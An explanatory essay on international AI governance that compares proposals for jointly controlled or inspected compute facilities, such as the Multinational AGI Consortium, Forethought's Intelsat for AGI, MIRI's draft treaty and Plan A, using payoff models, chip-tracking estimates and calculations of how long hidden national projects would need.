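# Jointly controlled international compute facilities as a way to hold states to AI restraint

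## What a jointly controlled compute facility is and what problem it addresses

A jointly controlled compute facility is one or more data centers where no single state can run a job on the AI chips without the consent of others. Several researchers have proposed that rival powers, chiefly the United States and China, move their largest AI projects into such facilities so that each could hold the others to an agreement on how far and how fast to develop AI. No such facility exists between rival powers. Companies own today's largest AI data centers, most of which are in the United States. The case for and against joint control therefore rests on written proposals, research on verification, simple models of how states behave, and the history of other installations that several countries ran together.

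### The commitment problem

Two states may both want AI development to go slowly and still race, because neither can rely on the other's promise. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States is close to building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds off. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the system.

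The table below uses a set of payoffs from the same paper. Each cell gives State A's payoff followed by State B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, a state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (10 against 2) and to race if it expects its rival to race (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race, and the difficulty is reaching the first. Suppose State A thinks that State B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to State A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so State A does better by holding back if *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be far from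 perfect and still work, provided that a mutual race is bad enough.

If the lone racer gets 12 instead of 2, racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both states still prefer 10 each to 1 each, but neither has reason to believe the other's promise not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this ordering to people who favour racing. It disputes the ordering because they may overrate the prize and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also warns that only the order of such payoffs is meaningful, so the one-in-nine figure is an illustration, not an estimate.

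States' incentives to race or pause depend on facts they may disagree about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think an uncontrolled ASI would be harmful enough, both pause without outside help. If they expect somewhat less harm, a mutual pause is stable only if each trusts the other. If they expect even less, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when neither state has a clear lead. The model also includes an asymmetric case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

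A promise also has to last. A government may sincerely prefer restraint when it signs an agreement but find, a few years later, that a short sprint in AI development would give it a decisive lead, so that the 2 in the table becomes 12. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the parties want the deal but cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper studies two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. When progress stays hidden for a fixed period before release, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The paper followed a public appeal in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow frontier AI development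 so that safety work could catch up. Other company leaders backed the appeal, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

Katzke and Futerman distinguish two remedies. A commitment device changes the payoffs so that holding back is the best choice even if the rival races. They doubt that any realistic device could do this when a state believes its survival is at stake. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged but makes cheating visible, so a state that cheats can expect its rival to race too. Joint control instead tries to remove the option of racing, so that nobody has to trust a state not to start a training run. This works only for the chips inside the facility, and only while the locks on them hold.

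### Compute, training and weights

AI developers build models from data, algorithms and compute, meaning both specialised chips and the calculations they perform. During training, the chips process huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training runs are usually measured by their total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

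Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit of comparison, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at its peak, but training runs achieve much less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume between 15 and 35 percent of the peak for the main phase of training. At 30 percent, a single H100 would take more than 50,000 years to complete a run of Grok 4's size, while 200,000 of them would take a little over three months.

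So many chips, wired together and cooled, are hard to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site operating in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, run for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds such sites through satellite images, building permits and company statements, without permission to enter them.

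Chips are also easier to keep from others than data, algorithms or trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that those three copy easily, whereas a chip is a physical object that only so many people can use at once. Whoever holds it can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it. The paper also notes that one copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run. A state that could not train a frontier model alone might therefore still run one if it obtained the weights.

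AI computing power is spread beyond a few visible sites. When Epoch AI opened its database of large sites, the 13 American ones in it held only about 15 percent of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and together hold a good deal of compute, and developers can spread one training run across more clusters. The runs that produce famous models also use only a minority of compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024; experiments, synthetic data and other research took the rest. Inference is separate from that spending and used roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. An agreement limited to the final run of each new model would not cover most of this activity.

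Satellite images can show a data center's buildings but not what the computers inside are doing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could complete 23 training runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The same site could instead be used to serve chatbot users. A foreign state needs some kind of access to know or decide what runs there.

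### Who can start a workload

Proposals for shared oversight differ in how much they share, and the simplest way to sort them is by who can start a workload. A workload is any job run on the chips, whether training, testing or inference.

In an *inspected national facility*, the owner can physically run the machines without anyone else's approval. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a detailed draft treaty of this type in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. These rules are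 strict, but approval is only a legal requirement, and the state keeps the machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. If a state expels the inspectors, they rely on diplomacy, sanctions and, ultimately, action to disrupt the project. They also concede that such a state might move quickly, because it would already have the chips.

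*Side-by-side national equipment* goes a step further, with each state bringing its own machines to a common site and running them itself. Foreign staff work nearby and would probably notice new racks or a rerouted cable within hours. Depending on the layout, they might also be able to cut the power. Each state has expensive property within the other's reach. This makes cheating riskier and quicker to detect, but each state can still start its own jobs without the other's permission.

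In a *jointly controlled facility*, a workload starts only when several states have authorised it. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would process a job only if it carried the digital signature of every party, much as some nuclear weapons will not arm until more than one authorised person has unlocked them. A key-holder is a person or body whose authorisation the system requires. Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and think that only extreme risks might justify it. They also point out that the veto that keeps any one party from acting rashly lets any party block beneficial work.

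Real proposals do not always fit one of these types. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists neutral data centers that the parties would jointly build and guard as one option for trustworthy verification of sensitive computing. It does not settle who would authorise a job, and a jointly guarded site could have either side-by-side equipment or a shared start switch.

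How much control states need to share under a deal depends partly on the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, inspection may be enough, since each state wants to hold back as long as it can see the other doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection is enough only if a state tempted to cheat fears its rivals' response and they can respond in time. Joint control is most attractive where rivals would discover cheating too late to respond. It may also ease a common problem with inspections, which must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping training clusters separate from military computers, and a purpose-built joint site would do that from the start.

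### Stopping one state and slowing all of them

Joint control is meant to stop any state from going ahead alone. It does not necessarily slow AI development, because if two states must both approve each workload, either can block what it opposes, but anything they both want can still go ahead.

The payoff table shows how the confusion arises. Joint control, if it works, rules out the two cells in which one state races while the other holds back. In the remaining cells, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Restraint looks like an easy choice only because the 1 describes two rivals racing against each other. A shared project removes much of what makes that race so unpleasant, which is the fear of losing it. Two governments might value a joint sprint at 12, more than the 10 from restraint, and approve every request from the engineers.

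Developing AI jointly would make states safer from each other, but it would not make them safer from the technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger of a common disaster depends on how far the most advanced system exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at its own pace as research and institutions improve. It does not depend on who owns that system. Scher and colleagues also distinguish a joint development project from a halt. They choose the halt because they believe that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system share human aims, and that an international body would know no better than a company.

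Joint control may slow AI development anyway. If every state holds a veto, the facility can go no faster than its most cautious member allows. A shared project can also give states less reason to rush. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would raise their contributions step by step while watching what the others put in. The more a country had committed, the less likely it would be to have a rival project of similar size hidden at home. Both arguments depend on what the members want, though, and a veto has no effect if none of them wants to use it.

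States can restrain AI development without sharing a facility. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, every state keeps its own data centers and accepts the same compute ceiling. The harder problem for them is algorithmic progress. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years, a run at their 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling could match one that initially took 27 times as much compute. They would therefore restrict chips and also some AI research, which control over a data center cannot limit.

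One aim can also follow the other. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for eventually lifting their proposed halt, including the creation of a single, globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

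## The main proposals and how much control each one shares

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international projects for advanced AI, and they mean different things by "international". One proposal would put all advanced AI development in a single guarded site. Others would let allies buy into an American project, or let rivals inspect each other's data centers. Most of these proposals would leave one state physically able to run the machines without anyone else's approval. Five questions help show this: who belongs to each project, what the members pool, where the chips are, who can start a workload, and whether the aim is to slow AI or to build it together.

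### A single facility for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most centralised design. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition but usually means AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban large training runs everywhere else, beginning with orders to cloud companies, which already track the size of the jobs on their machines. AI for narrow purposes, such as reading medical scans, could continue as before.

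Any state could join the laboratory, and all members would share its benefits, such as new medicines. The United States and China might champion the project. The most sensitive research would be open only to a small group of vetted scientists, so membership would not give a state access to it.

The facility would be in a neutral, secure place. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. The paper also considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow a wider range of research but make security and control harder.

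The consortium would build AI, but slowly. It would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs it could prove safe. If that worked, it would gradually make those designs more capable. If it didn't, the consortium would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

This proposal is the closest to a jointly controlled facility, because neither rival would have the chips on its own soil. But it does not specify which governments would have to approve a training run. If a simple majority could approve one, an outvoted member would have little more control than a state that had never joined. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside whether such a ban is politically feasible. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first imposing national bans, which could later grow into a treaty.

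### Joint projects to build AI

Most later proposals put more weight on building AI together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that a trained model is easy to copy, so the United States and China could share the best one. If both always had it, neither could use AI to dominate the other. A mere promise to share would not be credible, because either state could secretly develop a better model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged lab. As long as it stayed ahead of all competitors, each state would know that it had the best model available.

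The lab would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two states would also split inference compute roughly equally, because a state gets little use from a model if it can run only a few copies.

Goldstein and Salib reject a halt to advanced AI development. They argue that a state that gives up some nuclear weapons can spend the savings on housing or schools, whereas giving up advanced AI also means losing the science, medicine and wealth that might come from it. But they expect a joint lab to be more careful than two racing labs, since neither side would have to neglect safety for fear of falling behind.

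Their essay sets no rule for where the lab's chips would be located or who could start a job on them. The plan also relies on the lab staying ahead of every secret competitor, yet it gives each state a copy of the newest model and about half of the chips for running it. A state that wanted to cheat would therefore start from a very strong position. Both states would share the lab's results, but neither would gain any control over the other's machines.

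Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions, the most ambitious of which is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The other three are national rules for the largest training runs, an international agency to monitor those rules, and an agreement that only states with certified rules may import advanced chips. The partnership would carry out frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. It would begin with a pilot project, raise its investment in stages and then absorb the remaining allied projects.

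Belfield expects cost to push governments in this direction. A training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP might be possible by 2030, but it would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, hundreds of billions of dollars and about 5 gigawatts of power, roughly five times what Amazon's New Carlisle site has. Agreements with adversaries come only in the partnership's last phase. Until then, the partnership could make AI development among allies safer and more legitimate, but it would give neither China nor the United States a means of restraining the other.

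A blueprint that Oxford hosted in November 2025 proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the two AI superpowers, pool their resources to develop their own advanced AI. Such a project might give its members more bargaining power, but it could not by itself stop a training run in the United States or China.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most specific of the plans for building AI together, and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making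 chips. Other states, including China, and large companies could buy shares. China would not be a founder because Forethought assumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make it easier for China to take part.

The members would pool money and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP anywhere else.

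The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Certain major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, including choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on the model's values and deciding when to release it. Starting a training run would need only a simple majority, so the United States could approve one by itself, as long as the run followed a safety policy adopted in advance by a two-thirds vote.

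Forethought accepts this because it sees an all-American project as the most likely alternative, and the United States would be very unlikely to give up its lead for a minority vote. Two safeguards are meant to keep the United States from taking over everything once the project has built AGI. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches that shut down a data center from outside, and each founding state would hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically possible. A partner could use a kill switch to interrupt a run it opposes but not to prevent the run from starting, and using one against an American data center would probably end the partnership.

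The project would not slow AI at first. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and it would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner. In exchange, the project would have a large enough lead to pause for months at dangerous moments. That is a reasonable trade only if the members would use the lead to pause, and whether they would depends heavily on the US government.

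### National data centers under foreign inspection

Two other proposals include both the United States and China and aim directly at restraint. They leave most of the machines in national hands.

One proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. A coalition led by the United States and China would put the treaty into effect in stages and postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Under the treaty's article on chip consolidation, each state would keep its own chips under inspection rather than contribute them to a common pool. The parties would share only knowledge of where the chips are and how they are being used.

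The other is *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the two countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presented the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its main proposal is called Plan A.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would first take control of the supply of new chips, which they could do because only a few companies design the chips and a few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large sites. Finally, they would move nearly all of them to licensed data centers called "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's whitesites, and monitoring equipment would show both governments what the chips were doing.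 Astral Codex Ten expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop.

Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train the models. The two governments would cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap in both countries at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use the models to work on safety. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for a share of the benefits, but would have only a limited say.

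In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo describes an arrangement in which each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could see what the others were doing. Neither government would need the other's approval for each workload. Companies would publish their training methods and the activity of their research data centers, so a dangerous experiment would be visible within hours rather than at the next inspection.

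*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, an essay by another of the authors, argues that this openness makes a single global regulator unnecessary, because governments could compare their rules and negotiate until they matched. A central regulator that knew enough to make detailed safety rules would hold secrets that its staff might leak, while one that knew less could set only crude rules, such as a limit on compute. The drawback of openness is that secret projects could copy the published methods. The essay argues that governments could keep this risk low by limiting how many chips such projects could get.

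The agreement would give each government more than inspection rights over the other's new data centers. New American data centers would be in Mongolia, near China, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada, near the United States. Their chips would also need regular codes from the rival government to keep working. If the agreement collapsed, each side could switch off or overrun the other's new data centers. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

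The codes come close to joint control, since an American chip in Mongolia would work only as long as China allowed it. They would also soon cover most of the world's AI chips, since the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, by the figures in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. But each code would permit a chip to run any job, so China could not block one American training run and allow another. It could only threaten to shut down the American chips, knowing that the United States would probably do the same in return.

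Forethought doubts that either government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing with its data centers intact and destroying both countries' data centers, at enormous cost to its own economy. Destroying them would also leave China further behind. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent, but the reserves that would survive a breakdown reflect the balance before the deal, when the United States had ten times as much compute as China.

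The risks grow as chips accumulate. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster, so a burst that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks. Another hundredfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster than in 2030, and the same burst would take less than a day. That would leave very little time to detect a violation and decide how to respond. Forethought nevertheless supports the basic idea of the plan, but would prefer a version that limits new chips and lets software improve slowly.

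It is also hard to decide what counts as a violation. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban on the condition that the United States adopts one too. The reviewer doubts that governments would expose much of their economies to a rival without knowing how they would resolve such a dispute. Radar helps nuclear deterrence by detecting missile launches, but experts may disagree about whether an AI experiment is dangerous at all.

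One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thought openness and a mutual threat would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but the plan leaves the hardest part of joint control to the leaders of the day. A facility where both states had to approve each job would face the same disagreements, but a contested experiment would wait for approval instead of going ahead until someone stopped it, as it could under Plan A.

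More recent proposals focus on reaching a deal at all. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. Governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither measure gives either country any control over the other's chips (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

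### The proposals compared

The table compares the six proposals that would involve the United States.

| Proposal | Who belongs | What is pooled | Where the chips stand | Who can start a workload | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state that accepts the ban | All advanced AI development | One neutral site, perhaps in Singapore | The consortium, with no rule on which states must agree | Build slowly, safety first |
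| Joint US-China lab (Goldstein and Salib) | United States and China | Talent, knowledge, money and compute | Unspecified | Unspecified | Build together |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | United States, allies and companies | Frontier training runs | Facilities with extensive security controls | The US-led partnership | Build together |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founders; others can buy in | Money, compute and ownership of the models | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | The United States, by simple majority | Build together, with room to pause |
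| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Coalition led by the United States and China | Monitoring | Monitored national facilities | The state that holds the chips, though it needs approval for larger permitted runs | Halt |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | United States and China, then others | Monitoring, research results and control of chip supply | National whitesites; new ones in Mongolia and Canada | Companies under their own government; the rival can switch off new sites | Slow down, then build |

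Most of the plans share little control, as the column on who can start a workload shows. Forethought's plan has a common budget, a board and a treaty, but the United States could still approve a training run alone. The draft treaty's only barrier to a forbidden run is legal. Plan A shares more control because the rival can turn the new chips off, but a government would still not need permission to start a particular job.

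States can share the power to stop a data center more easily than the power to approve each workload. A state can use a kill switch without knowing much about what the chips are doing, and it may never have to. To approve a workload, a state needs to understand it, which means seeing some of the other side's methods. The states also need a way to settle disagreements quickly enough for the work to continue. This may be why Forethought and the AI Futures Project both chose kill switches.

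The proposals also differ on whether to include China from the start. The Belfield and Forethought proposals begin with allies, which makes agreement easier but leaves the main rivalry in place. The plans that treat China as an equal partner from the start either give no rules for running a common facility or keep the facilities national. None of the six combines a neutral site, participation by both rivals and a rule that each rival must approve every workload, so a facility with all three would have to combine parts of several plans.

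### Open shareholding as an alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that governments might not need a joint project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop AGI and that investors around the world be able to own shares in them. The companies would have stronger corporate governance and follow government safety rules, and investors would be protected against expropriation.

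Bostrom's main argument is that companies, stock markets and property law already exist, while a new intergovernmental project would need long negotiations and might come too late if AGI is near. Foreign investors would also profit if the leading company succeeded, which would give their countries less reason to sabotage it or race against it. States would not have to hand over their data centers to get either advantage.

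But shareholders cannot stop a government from taking over a company whose chips are on its territory, or from ordering it to run a military project. They can vote at the annual meeting, and perhaps sue, but they do not control the machines. China could own a tenth of an American AI company and still be unable to stop the US government from doing either. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that the United States already has the legal means to do so, citing earlier nationalisations and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

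Forethought's plan deliberately separates a share of the profits from a say over the machines. Companies and individuals could buy shares in the project, but only states could vote. Open shareholding might reassure a country that fears missing out on the wealth from AI, but a country that fears an attack needs some way to stop the machines. Bostrom's model would provide one only if governments added a separate agreement. The model allows such agreements, so foreign investment could accompany joint control of the chips.

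## How much computing must be pooled, and why states would join

A shared facility restrains its members only if they cannot do the same work at home. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which the United States has 75 and China 15. Those are roughly Epoch AI's estimates, according to OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If each country puts 10 units into a joint facility, the facility has 20. China keeps 5 units at home and the United States keeps 65, more than three times the facility's total, so the arrangement would restrain China but hardly affect the United States.

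If each country instead contributed 90 percent of its compute, the facility would have 81 units. The United States would keep 7.5 and China 1.5. Neither could quickly match the facility, although the American reserve would still be five times the size of China's. The amount left outside the facility is what matters, so the main proposals limit that amount and give less detail on how much each state must contribute.

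### Rules for compute outside the facility

The table compares four such rules. The first two limit the size of a training run, and the last two are meant to account for the chips.

| Proposal | Limit outside the shared or monitored sites | What a state could still do there |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | No training run above a set amount of compute | Smaller runs, on any number of chips |
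| Intelsat for AGI | No run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP without the project's approval | A run twice the size of Grok 4's, on any number of chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No unmonitored cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week |
| Plan A | No undeclared chips | Whatever the chips that inspectors miss can do, about 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's compute |

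Forethought's limit would let members repeat every training run known so far. It is meant to keep them from competing with the project's much larger runs. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a unified national project could reach 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027, which is 300 times Forethought's limit. Members that wanted to exceed the limit would have to accept oversight to show that the new model could not automate much of AI research. Forethought expects the project to revise the limit as algorithms improve.

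A limit on runs leaves the chips where they are, so a state with 65 units at home could obey the rule for years and then break it in an afternoon. MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters would make that much harder. According to the notes to its draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where the treaty's oversight begins, and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where its ban begins. The limit would also leave nearly all hobbyists unaffected, since few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips.

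Such a low limit is hard to enforce. According to the notes, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, those with 10,000 are probably easy too, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A state could therefore scatter its chips across small sites and link them later. One remedy would be to start with the largest sites and work down, for example by requiring states to declare all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and all those above 10,000 in the next thirty. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect. But a slow start would give cheats more time to hide chips.

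### How much could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the project's scenario, describes how companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors account for every company that has more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1 percent of past sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

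The often-quoted figure of 98.5 percent located and 1.5 percent hidden comes from Astral Codex Ten. According to Hamamoto, in the scenario's main text each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

Smuggling shows how large that uncertainty is today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If that was 15 percent of the world's compute, the world had about 13 million H100-equivalents. A 1.5 percent share would be 200,000, which is below even Epoch AI's lowest estimate for smuggled chips.

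Beijing may know where most of these chips are and could declare them. But a foreign inspector could not check the declaration against the sellers' records, which trace the chips only as far as the smuggler. Friedman therefore objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan depends more on trust than its supporters suggest, because each side must still rely on the other's initial declaration.

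Chips already smuggled would matter less as the world's total computing power grows. Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029 under the scenario, and 660,000 would be 0.2 percent of that. The estimate of 1 to 1.5 percent is therefore plausible for 2029, provided governments track new chips much better than they have so far.

### How long a hidden project would need

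The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Suppose the joint facility uses 10 percent of the world's compute for 100 days to train a model. In the scenario's 2029, that would be 28 million H100-equivalents and a run of about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. A hidden project with 1.5 percent would have 4.2 million. To do the same run it would need

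100 days × (10 ÷ 1.5) = 667 days,

or 1.8 years. That is far less than a decade. But final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a project that had to repeat all the research would need ten times as long, or 18 years.

Better algorithms shorten both times. If the compute needed falls by a factor *a* each year, a hidden project can wait *s* years and then start with less computing to do. If the work would take *D* years with today's algorithms, the project finishes after *s* + *D*/*a*<sup>*s*</sup> years. The table shows the result for a project that starts at the best moment, has no chips beyond its original 4.2 million and can use every new algorithm.

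| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Final run only | Final run and the research behind it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| One-fifth | 1.8 years | 11 years |
| One-half | 1.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Two-thirds | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |

The last row uses the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a project that had to repeat all the research would finish soonest by waiting two years and nine months and then working for eleven months, which would cut the total from 18 years to less than four. The total would stay above a decade only if the computing needed fell by no more than about a fifth each year.

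A hidden project that matched one of the facility's training runs would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage, because the facility may have trained several better models in the meantime. This protection disappears if the members agree to pause, and the longer the pause, the closer a hidden project would come to matching the facility's best model. Members that restrict training at the facility therefore need stricter limits on computing elsewhere.

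Researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving at the current rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows that progress. If they are right, a hidden project with few chips would make little algorithmic progress on its own. But their model assumes that software cannot improve itself in a runaway burst, so it cannot be used to rule one out.

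Plan A's open research would also help a hidden project, moving it from the right-hand column of the table toward the left. The plan tries to compensate by steering developers toward larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because governments cannot recall a published idea the way they can switch off a data center. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report the team's view that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This is more convincing while the open projects are advancing than during the plan's five-year pause.

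According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would have to get what they wanted from the deal within a decade or two, before hidden projects matured or ordinary university computers became powerful enough to train a dangerous model.

### What the leader gives up and what the follower gains

An equal limit on domestic compute would require very unequal contributions. If each country could keep only one of the 100 units, the United States would hand over 74 and China 14. If each also had a veto over the facility, the United States could no longer freely use most of the world's compute, while China would gain a say over six times as much compute as it has now.

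Delay also helps the leader, at least in chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, expects China to produce only 1 to 2 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, after 1 to 4 percent in 2025. An American government that believes these figures may expect better terms if it waits. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to give the United States more time and leverage. China's government, if it accepts the same figures, has reason to sign early, as long as the agreement freezes or closes the gap.

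The leader would mainly gain protection from an accident and from what a frightened rival might do. Forethought suggests more practical incentives. Members of its proposed project would share the cost of a training run, which might reach a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The project would attract foreign researchers who might otherwise hesitate to help one country dominate the rest. Americans reluctant to work for a purely national project, or to accept its security rules, might also join an international one. The United States would get priority access to chips, and the allies that make them might agree to sell the best ones only to the project.

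Forethought's list of threats is longer and harsher. Allies could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, or supply them to China instead. They could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or build a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI". Some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or even war.

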